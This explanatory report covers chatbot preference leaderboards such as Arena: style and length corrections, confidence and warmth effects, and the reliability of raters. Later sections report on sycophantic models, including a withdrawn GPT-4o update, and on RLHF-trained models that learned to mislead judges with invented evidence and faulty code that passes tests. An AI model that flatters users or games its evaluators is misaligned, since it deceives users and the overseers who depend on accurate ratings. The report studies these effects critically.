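A representative panel can still produce a ranking that suits few of its members. If the panel were divided like population 1, the combined ranking would put the minority's favourite last. Separate rankings for each group would help if the raters within each group had similar preferences. Grouping by age might achieve this, but in the biology example the raters' preferences differed because of what they needed at that moment, which a census doesn't record.

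### A fixed standard or real use

A fixed standard makes votes easier to interpret, since a reader knows what the winner was better at. It also lets a site compare this year's votes with last year's. But the people who write the standard and choose the prompts decide what gets judged, and they may leave out things that users care about. When Petrova and colleagues compared HUMAINE with HELM, a collection of fixed tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in HUMAINE but 13th on HELM. They see this as a gap between technical accuracy and what people prefer, which could exist even if both rankings are right.

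Open voting records which answers people chose when they asked their own questions and judged for their own reasons. This helps a company that wants to know which chatbot the public will like. It is less useful to a hospital choosing a model to summarise patient records, because the hospital can say what a good summary must contain, and Arena's voters were probably judging something else. The hospital would do better to write its own criteria and have clinicians rate answers to its own prompts, even if it can afford only a few hundred ratings. That is too few to separate two close models, but about 100 decisive ratings can be enough to detect a 100-point gap on the task it cares about.

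HUMAINE shows that a site can ask voters to pick an overall winner and judge separate qualities in the same comparison. Arena could do this in a random sample of its battles, so most visitors would still face only one question. Readers could then see how often the overall winner was also the answer the voter considered more accurate. Voters could still be wrong about accuracy, and checking their judgments would take someone with the knowledge and time to verify the facts.

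## The effect of length and formatting on votes

An answer's style consists of the features that can change while its content stays the same. Headings, bullet points and bold text are clear examples, because a program can strip them out without changing a word. Length is harder to classify. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) shows several models' explanations of what HTTP stands for. All are correct, but one is very short and another is much longer. A word count can't distinguish a long answer that only repeats the point from one that also explains what HTTP does, which a beginner would want to know.

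### Which answers win

Longer answers win more often. On SEAL Showdown, Scale AI found that an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than its rival, and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. If the remaining 13% were ties, the longer answer won about 77% of decisive votes, equivalent to a lead of 210 Elo points. Some of that lead may be due to quality, since a better model might also write longer answers.

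Findeis and colleagues looked at more features in Arena's votes. For each battle, they asked an LLM which answer showed a given trait more, then compared its choice with the user's vote. They scored each trait as follows:

strength = κ × share of battles in which the trait separates the two answers

Here κ is agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. A trait that separates the answers in half of all battles, where the answer with more of it wins 67% of those, would have a strength of 0.17. Structured formatting had the highest strength of any trait, at 0.17, followed by verbosity at 0.16, while factual correctness scored 0.11. These scores don't prove that voters care more about formatting than about facts, because if both answers are usually correct, correctness separates few pairs and can't score highly.

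The same measure gives a more useful comparison on MultiPref, a dataset in which several people rated the same answers. The strength of verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 for the two sets of expert ratings, 0.37 for both sets of non-expert ratings, and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo as a judge. Experts also preferred longer answers, which suggests that the extra text often contained something useful. Non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo preferred them more strongly, which suggests that they gave some credit for length alone.

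### Adding style to the equation

Style control estimates the effect of style on votes and removes it from the scores. It does this by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry equation:

log-odds(A over B) = s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The four z terms measure how much the two answers differ in length, headings, lists and bold text. The γ coefficients measure how strongly each difference affects the vote, and they are the same for every model. The site estimates the coefficients and the scores together, then ranks models by s alone.

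For a feature with amounts f_A and f_B in the two answers, the difference is:

z = normalize[ (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B) ]

Dividing the difference by the sum makes it proportional. Before normalizing, a 20-token gap gives a value of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. Normalizing then puts all the features on a common scale, usually with one standard deviation as the unit.

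Suppose models A and B meet 1,000 times, and the only style difference is length:

| B's answer | Battles | B's wins | Log-odds for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit longer | 800 | 440 | 0.201 |
| One unit shorter | 200 | 80 | −0.405 |

B wins 520 battles, so the ordinary fit puts it 14 Elo points ahead. With a length term, the two rows give two equations:

(s_B − s_A) + γ = 0.201

(s_B − s_A) − γ = −0.405

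Adding the two equations gives s_B − s_A = −0.102, and subtracting them gives γ = 0.303. Each unit of length therefore adds about 53 points, and A leads B by 18 points after adjusting for length. B had won more battles because it wrote the longer answer four times out of five.

The calculation works because B sometimes wrote the shorter answer. If B's answer had been one unit longer every time, these battles alone could not have separated the effect of length from the difference between the models. Estimating γ would then have required battles between other models.

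### What changed in 2024

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high on Arena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* pointed to the model's distinctive use of lists and line breaks, and to the number of requests that its rival Claude refused. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, introduced style control to Arena.

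Length had by far the largest coefficient:

| Feature | Coefficient | Elo points per unit | Coefficient with length left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 0.111 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 4 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 | 0.056 |

When LMSYS left length out of the equation, the coefficient for lists more than tripled. Long answers presumably contain more lists, so the coefficient for lists included some of the effect of length. The same thing can happen with any feature that is left out.

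The correction changed many ranks, both overall and on a subset of hard prompts:

| Model | Overall rank | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Grok-2 | 2 → 5 | 2 → 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

LMSYS listed Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but its overall rank stayed the same. ChatGPT-4o was first in both rankings.

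Formatting mattered more to some models than its small coefficients suggest. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th when LMSYS corrected only for length, and to 8th when it corrected only for formatting. Many models had similar scores, so a few points could move a model several places.

### What Arena does now

Style control is probably now the default for Arena's text ranking. In April 2025 the headline ranking was still uncorrected, since the experimental Llama 4 Maverick was second there and fifth with style control. The default seems to have changed by that August, when Arena announced that its search leaderboard would return to "ordinary Bradley-Terry" because style affected search votes differently. This implies that other leaderboards were using the correction.

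A later exchange suggests the same thing. In *Text style control is out of sync*, the user andreferretti complained that a model in the website's top ten was missing from Arena's style-controlled data. The maintainer treated this as an error and updated the data.

Arena publishes the text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without the correction, so readers can check how much it matters. The other six arenas, which cover web development and image and video generation, have only one version. The uncorrected ranking is a better guide to which chatbot people will enjoy using. A company that feeds a model's answers into another program has more reason to use the corrected ranking, because no one will see the formatting.

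*Sentiment Control*, which LMArena published in April 2025, added emoji count and tone to the original four features. An LLM labeled the tone of each answer on a scale from very negative to very positive. With this correction, Grok 3 fell and Claude 3.7 rose. Arena said it would soon extend the correction to every category, but its changelog, which starts in July 2025, does not list this change.

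The same feature, such as tone, can be style for one prompt and content for another. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to prompts such as "Roast me". Someone who types that wants an insulting answer, so correcting for tone would penalize the model for doing what the user asked.

Arena has since used the same method to correct a bias unrelated to style. When Arena turns an ordinary chat into a battle, a model has an advantage if a model from the same company wrote the earlier replies. In May 2026, Arena added a term to the equation to remove that advantage.

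### Length correction for LLM judges

LMSYS cites an earlier correction for LLM judges, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by Dubois and colleagues. The corrected version of AlpacaEval estimates how often the judge would prefer a model's answers to GPT-4-Turbo's if the two were equally long. According to LMSYS, it measures the difference in length like this:

z = tanh[ (f_A − f_B) / σ ]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and the function tanh levels off at 1. A difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a difference of three as 0.995, so very long answers don't dominate the estimate. A 20-token gap counts the same whether the answers are short or long, unlike in Arena's version.

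Correcting for the judge's preference for length brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Arena's, even though Arena's voters also prefer longer answers. This may be because judges have a stronger preference for length than voters do. The MultiPref figures fit this explanation, although GPT-4-Turbo's 0.38 was barely above the 0.37 for non-experts.

Researchers can test a correction for LLM judges by checking whether it brings the judges closer to human votes. That check doesn't work for style control, which adjusts the ranking built from the human votes themselves. A better check would be whether the adjusted ranking agrees more closely than the original does with tests that have known answers. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) made a similar comparison for LLM judges and found that their preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of a model's behaviour.

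### What the correction removes and what it misses

Style control removes the effect of whatever tends to accompany length, including quality. In the example with 1,000 battles, suppose B's answers were longer because B had checked its calculations and shown the working, and voters preferred them for the checking. The votes and word counts would be the same, so the fit would still take 53 points per unit away from B and put A first. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which could make an answer both longer and better.

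Scale AI's correction for loading time raises the same doubt. Showdown's users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suggests that they may have taken the wait as a sign of careful thought. Correcting for loading time alone moved the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. But the thinking versions of Claude models are slower because they reason before answering, and they beat the ordinary versions on harder prompts. The correction may therefore have removed some of the credit they earned for better reasoning.

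Correcting for formatting is easier to defend. OpenAI's o3 often answered without Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text. Correcting for Markdown alone raised o3 from ninth place to fifth. A developer could ask the model to format its answers, so the lower rank was weak evidence of what o3 could do. When Scale AI applied all its corrections together, though, o3 was back in ninth place.

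Style control can also remove too little. It gives each feature one average effect, so opposite preferences can cancel out. If half of users prefer long answers and the other half prefer short ones equally strongly, the coefficient for length is zero and the correction for length does nothing, even though length influences every vote.

Bakshi and colleagues found a pattern that such preferences could explain. In their newer file of Arena votes, results were more lopsided between models with similar formatting. Each standard deviation of similarity raised the log-odds by about 9%. One explanation is that differences in formatting pull voters in various directions and partly hide differences in quality. However, similar wording predicted lopsided results better, and formatting added little once the analysis included wording.

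### Changing style alone

An experiment could settle much of this by showing some voters an answer with its formatting and others the same answer without it. Any consistent difference in votes would then come from the formatting. In 2024 LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials on length and formatting.

Formatting is easy to change in such a trial, but its effect is small. If the 2024 coefficients are right, a one-unit difference in lists, headings and bold text together corresponds to about 13 Elo points, which would take nearly 6,000 decisive votes to detect. Detecting the effect of bold text alone would take about 87,000. Detecting a one-unit difference in length would take only about 510, but it is hard to shorten an answer that much without removing information.

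In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji created answers with deliberate flaws and asked crowd workers, experts and LLMs to compare them. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. This is good evidence that raters can penalize brevity and poor language heavily. The study doesn't isolate the effect of length, though, because an answer that is too short may also leave out something the user needs.

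### Have developers adapted?

With style control, padding every answer should no longer raise a model's Arena score much. A developer can still raise the score through features the equation doesn't include, for example by switching from bullet points to tables or making the model sound warmer.

There is little direct evidence that developers have done this. LMArena said in April 2025 that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones, as one would expect if developers were turning to features the correction missed. But the headline ranking was still uncorrected at the time, so developers had little reason to work around the correction. They may also have made their models more expressive because their own customers liked it.

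Arena's published history of its corrected and uncorrected rankings allows a partial test of whether developers have stopped relying on length and formatting. The gap between a model's two scores shows how much it gains from those features, and it should be smaller for newer models if developers have stopped relying on them. A smaller gap wouldn't show whether developers had improved the content or moved on to features that Arena doesn't measure. Finding out would require measuring those other features or testing the content separately.

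## Confident, polite and agreeable answers that are wrong

A wrong answer can win a battle if the voter misses the error and likes how the answer is worded. Arena's style control corrects for length and formatting, but not for how certain or agreeable an answer sounds.

An assertive answer presents its claims as settled. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed some people a chatbot's answer that began by claiming that plant experts agree on the best care for a snake plant. It then recommended daily watering and direct sunlight. In fact, the soil should dry out between waterings, and the plant does better in indirect light.

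A warm answer is friendly and enthusiastic. In an experiment by Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), reported in *The Decision to Verify*, the chatbot opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. In one case it wrongly named Asian elephants as the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins. Politeness is milder than warmth, and a formal answer can be polite without being warm.

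A sycophantic model changes its answer to match what the user already believes. It agrees with a user who says they water their snake plant every day, and also with one who says they water theirs once a year. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophantic only when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance, so agreeing with a user who is right doesn't count.

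The argument that these qualities distort arena rankings has four steps:

1. Raters often can't check facts, or don't.
2. Confident, warm or agreeable answers get higher ratings.
3. The gain can be larger than the penalty for an error.
4. Rankings built from such ratings therefore reward tone over truth.

The evidence gets weaker as the argument goes on.

### Do people notice errors?

Warren and colleagues recruited 5,151 US adults who used AI chatbots at least once a month. Each participant saw a screenshot of one question and one answer, about snake plants, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. After at least 30 seconds, participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right.

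Correct answers received an average rating of 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, a gap of 0.16 standard deviations. If one person rated a correct answer and another rated a wrong one, the correct answer would get the higher rating only about 55% of the time, counting ties as half. Yet the errors were not subtle. The wrong physics answer multiplied mass by force instead of dividing force by mass, and the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

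People cared about the errors once they knew about them. Participants trusted correct answers more than wrong ones by 0.08 standard deviations before learning which answers were wrong, and by 1.9 standard deviations afterwards.

The experiment probably understates how well an Arena voter can spot errors. A battle shows two answers, so a voter who sees an acceleration of 2 in one and 8 in the other knows that at least one is wrong. Voters also write their own prompts and may know the subject. But little depends on their vote, and in a separate survey of 1,000 US chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that only 14 respondents said they always verified answers, while 39 said they never did. About 39% said an important or high-stakes subject motivated them to check.

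Yazan and colleagues gave 199 paid participants six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on screen and a web search button below it. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three. A browser extension logged which pages participants opened. Of the participants, 82 visited ordinary websites on all six questions and 63 never did.

Whether participants checked an answer depended much more on the person than on the question, and those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look at other sources. Whether the chatbot was right did not significantly affect whether participants checked. If Arena's visitors behave the same way, voters will often miss errors because nothing about the answer prompts them to look it up. Arena's visitors may check less, since the participants were paid and had a search button in front of them.

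### Confidence and warmth

Some of the main experiments on tone date from 2023 and used models that are now obsolete, but they are still informative because they tested the raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowd workers to look for ten kinds of error in 900 texts and a different group to rate the texts' overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

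In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to sound assertive and persuasive, to sound cautious and uncertain, or to use simpler or more complex language. The models wrote 1,500 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Texts rated as more assertive also tended to be rated higher in quality, with a correlation of 0.68.

The correlation doesn't show that tone raised the ratings, since good answers may sound more assertive. Comparing answers written under different hidden instructions is a better test. Assertive answers scored slightly higher than ordinary ones and cautious answers scored lowest, so sounding unsure seems to lower ratings more than sounding certain raises them. But the cautious answers were also less useful. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and one model responded to a question about making sloe gin with a disclaimer about its limited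 knowledge and an explanation of ordinary gin.

The ratings of factual errors are stronger evidence. Hosking and colleagues left out refusals and checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The crowd workers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also thought cautious answers had more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. The researchers wrote the instructions, so they were not neutral judges, but this is still good evidence that a confident tone helps hide mistakes.

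In 2025, Warren and colleagues marked some answers as high or low confidence, using signs such as a label, a percentage or a phrase in the answer, regardless of whether the answers were right. Participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. In the same group, correct answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the sign of confidence affected the ratings as much as correctness did.

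The effect of warmth is less certain. Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a warm chatbot or a neutral one that gave the same facts. When the chatbot was wrong, people chose its answer more often if it was warm. Warmth doubled the estimated odds, so someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have a 67% chance with the warm one. This result came from one of several tests and was only moderately significant (p = 0.03).

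Participants' accuracy on those questions didn't differ significantly between the two chatbots. This is possible because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's answer could still pick another wrong one. The experiment also measured which answer people believed, not which they preferred.

The effect of warmth on actual votes is hard to separate from the effects of other features. Findeis and colleagues compared the experimental Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had entered on Arena with the public version. The Arena version's answers were more enthusiastic and longer in nearly every pair, so either trait could explain its high score. Preferences may also depend on the subject. In PRISM, a set of about 8,000 rated conversations on controversial topics, Findeis and colleagues found a preference for polite and less casual language that did not stand out in Arena's data.

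### Agreeing with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. They also found, in existing data on human preferences, that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. People sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. The researchers concluded that human ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy.

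The more recent study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tested this on Arena's votes. They took 12,759 battles in which the user had made at least one claim, and had an LLM grade how far each answer supported the user's position. The winner was more agreeable than the loser in 28.4% of battles, less agreeable in 19.8%, and equally agreeable in the rest. When one answer was more agreeable, it won 59% of the time.

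The next step was to split the results by whether the user's claim was valid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did the same for HH-RLHF, a set of crowd workers' choices that Anthropic collected, and Community Alignment, which has ratings from people in five countries. The figures show how many percentage points more often the winner was the more agreeable answer:

| User's claim | Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
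|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +7.8 | +9.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and appears mostly where agreement is appropriate. This is only partly reassuring about Arena, where the largest gap in the table is for moral claims that the grader considered invalid. Arena's gap was also larger when a lot depended on the claim (16.3 points) than when little did (7.8 points).

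The +23.4 figure may be imprecise. The researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, and if this one had barely more than 100, its margin of error would be about 14 points. The true gap would probably still be above zero, but it might be no larger than the gap for valid claims. On a stricter yes-or-no measure, winners showed inappropriate agreement only slightly more often than losers.

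An LLM made all these judgements. It matched the majority of three human raters on 92% of 299 test items, so its grades are reasonable but not perfect. The two answers in a battle also usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may have won because it was clearer or more complete.

Arena may also miss some of the sycophancy a model shows in normal use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a matching user profile before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. A visitor who types one question to two anonymous models will not see that effect.

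### When a wrong answer beats a right one

Tone can affect which answer wins only if raters sometimes prefer a wrong answer that sounds good to a correct one that doesn't. Wu and Aji tested a related trade-off in 2023 by having GPT-4 write twelve kinds of answer to each of 40 general questions, varying length, language mistakes and factual errors. Some errors were absurd. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

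A crowd of 377 workers made 5,280 comparisons, with a 20-second wait before they could submit each one. Twenty people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged 200 of the same comparisons. The table gives some of the Elo ratings:

| Answer | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1,091 | 1,162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1,029 |
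| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1,015 | 1,108 |
| Several minor errors, about 100 words | 1,032 | 1,024 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1,025 | 892 |

The crowd rated long answers with major errors 55 points above short correct ones, which implies that the wrong answer would win 58% of the time. The experts rated the short correct answers 137 points above the long wrong ones. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered the crowd's rating by 121 points, while adding several major errors lowered it by only 66. The crowd also rated fluent answers with major errors slightly above correct ones with grammatical mistakes.

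The crowd's result is fairly reliable because each kind of answer appeared in 880 comparisons. Each kind appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, so the experts' 137-point gap could be partly chance. They preferred the long correct answer to the long one with major errors by 270 points, a larger gap that is harder to attribute to chance.

This experiment shows that surface features can outweigh major errors, but it varied length and grammar rather than confidence or warmth. Warren and colleagues found that a sign of high confidence raised perceived accuracy by about as much as an error lowered it, and neither effect depended significantly on the other. A wrong answer with a high-confidence sign would therefore get about the same average rating as a correct answer with a low-confidence one.

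### When approval becomes the goal of training

The gap between approval and correctness can grow if a developer trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this with a small Llama 2 model in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice.

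The researchers trained a reward model on Arena votes and used its scores to train the Llama model. They then hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, to judge its answers. The judges could consult the passage, had three minutes for each question and earned twice as much for a correct decision. Wen and colleagues compared their decisions on the model's answers before and after training. They also tried a reward model trained on ratings for this particular task:

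| | Arena votes, before | Arena votes, after | Task ratings, before | Task ratings, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' decisions that were wrong | 40.8% | 48.2% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Wrong answers that judges accepted | 46.7% | 70.2% | 41.0% | 65.1% |

After training with the reward model based on Arena votes, the model had 9.4 percentage points more of its answers accepted by the judges, but it was correct barely more often. It had learned to select favourable evidence, invent evidence, and make consistent arguments for false conclusions. In a parallel experiment on programming, another model learned to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people usually try.

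These results are good evidence that training on approval can make errors harder to catch. They don't show that Arena votes are especially likely to cause this, because the task ratings had a similar effect. The judges also saw only one answer and had a time limit, whereas Arena voters see two answers and have no time limit. The trained model became more persuasive through its arguments as well as its tone.

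In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that had made it flatter users and agree with them too much. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The case shows that training on approval can go wrong in a real product, but it isn't evidence of what Arena's voters prefer, because the ratings came from ChatGPT's own users.

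An LLM judge can cause the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising them had raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. But the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to do this, and values picked at random sometimes had the opposite effect.

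### What Arena's votes reward

The most direct comparison of tone and truth in Arena's votes is a study by Findeis and colleagues, first published in September 2025. It covers 10,000 English conversations from June to August 2024. The study measures a trait's strength as the share of battles won by the answer with more of that trait, minus the share that answer lost, so a strength of 0.10 means 10 more wins than losses per 100 battles.

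| The answer with more of this trait | Strength |
|---|---|
| Structured formatting | 0.17 |
| Length | 0.16 |
| Factual correctness | 0.11 |
| Confidence | 0.10 |
| Admitting limits or uncertainty | −0.05 |
| Avoidant tone | −0.07 |

On this measure, confidence helped an answer about as much as factual correctness did, and their margins of error overlap. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found an 8.6-point gap for agreeable answers, which is the same kind of figure, so agreeableness helped by a similar amount in their sample.

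Similar strengths for accuracy and confidence don't show that voters care about them equally, because far fewer pairs of answers may differ in accuracy. Suppose one answer is more accurate in only 15% of battles and wins 87% of those. Accuracy would then have a strength of 0.11. If one answer were more confident in half of all battles and won 60% of those, confidence would have a strength of 0.10, even though voters responded to it much less each time.

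The traits also overlap, because a model may sound more confident when its answer is correct. Nobody checked the facts for this comparison either. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another language model, judged which answer was more correct, and it may have favored answers with a confident tone. Battles in which the wrong answer sounded more confident would settle the question, but Findeis and colleagues don't report those separately.

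A worked example shows how tone could change a ranking even if voters always prefer the truth when they see it. Suppose model A answers 90% of questions correctly and model B answers 80%, and their errors are independent. In 18% of battles only A is right, and in 8% only B is. Voters notice the error in a share q of these 26% and pick the correct answer. They decide every other battle on tone, and B's more appealing style wins 55% of those. A's win rate is then:

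P(A beats B) = 0.18q + 0.45 × (1 − 0.26q)

| Errors that voters notice | A's win rate | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | −35 |
| 30% | 46.9% | −22 |
| 50% | 48.2% | −13 |
| 80% | 50.0% | 0 |
| All | 51.3% | +9 |

A makes half as many errors as B but ranks below it unless voters notice about 80% of them.

Tone matters more as models improve. If A is right 98% of the time and B 96%, A still makes half as many errors as B. But exactly one of them is right in only about 6% of battles, and B leads by 26 points even if voters notice every error. Obvious errors may also have become rarer. Yazan and colleagues looked for hard questions among those where Arena's voters had marked both search answers as bad, and found that newer models could answer most of them.

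B's advantage in the example depends on the models differing in tone. If every model is equally confident and friendly, tone can't affect their ranking, however much voters like it. Findeis and colleagues found that recent Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models had become more alike in how much they compliment users, although they still differed in other traits.

Arena voters favor correct answers, but they also favor confident and agreeable ones. The available evidence does not support the stronger claim that rankings reward tone over truth. Near the top of the table, where a few points separate the models, a small advantage in tone could still decide the order.

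### Better raters

Wu and Aji's results support using more careful raters, since their experts penalised major errors about four times as heavily as the crowd did. The experts were well educated but had no special knowledge of the questions, which suggests that care accounts for some of the difference. Hosking and colleagues also recommend training raters and paying them for good work.

Pay and experience don't solve the problem if raters lack time. The judges in Wen and colleagues' study were paid and experienced, but when they judged answers from a model trained on Arena votes, they still got 48% of their decisions wrong, hardly better than guessing between two options. The correct answers for the same test were set by three to five people per question, with no time limit. It is practical to rate a sample of battles that carefully, but not millions.

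Asking voters to rate accuracy separately doesn't help if they haven't noticed the error. It didn't help the crowd workers in Wu and Aji's study, who gave short correct answers 963 points for accuracy and short answers with major errors 955.

Judging accuracy separately helped an LLM judge. When GPT-4 gave one overall verdict, it rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones, 1,206 to 1,096. When it judged only accuracy, it rated the short correct answers higher, 1,158 to 993. A site could use an LLM to flag battles in which the winning answer may be wrong, then have people check them. Relying on the flags alone would be risky, because the judge also misses errors and would miss some of them systematically.

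### Help with checking facts

Showing people the truth changed their judgement a great deal in Warren and colleagues' experiment. That makes fact-checking aids attractive, but the ones tested there had small effects. Source icons, for example, didn't significantly change perceived accuracy compared with an answer that had no aid. Signs of confidence changed the ratings but couldn't help people tell correct answers from wrong ones, because the researchers had assigned them without regard to correctness.

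A reliable sign of confidence might work better, but people might believe it even when it was wrong. Interviews by Warren and colleagues suggest that some would. One participant took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked its answer, so they wouldn't need to.

Access to a search engine is not enough either. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate. Those who consulted other AI tools were somewhat more accurate overall, but not significantly more accurate on questions the first chatbot got wrong. Participants chose what to consult, so the tools may not have caused the difference. If arena voters consulted other AI tools, one company's model would also influence votes on another's.

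Wen and colleagues tried to detect misleading answers from a model's internal activity. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on answers that had become persuasive through ordinary training.

### Measuring accuracy separately

Arena could try to correct for confidence as it does for length, but the result would be hard to defend. A well-founded answer should sound confident, and subtracting points for confidence would penalise it along with an unfounded one. A better test is whether a model is more confident when it is right, but that requires knowing which of its answers are correct.

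Tests with known answers measure accuracy regardless of how an answer sounds. Readers can compare the results with arena scores to see whether a popular model is also accurate. But these tests cover only questions with settled answers, and they can't show whether Arena's voters were misled.

Checking a random sample of battles would show how often wrong answers win. At the four minutes per battle that the Berkeley students took, one person could check 1,000 battles in about 67 hours. If exactly one of the two answers was correct in a quarter of those battles, the site could estimate how often the wrong answer had beaten the correct one to within about 6 percentage points. Hard questions would take longer or need a specialist. The checks would also show which models had won most often with wrong answers.
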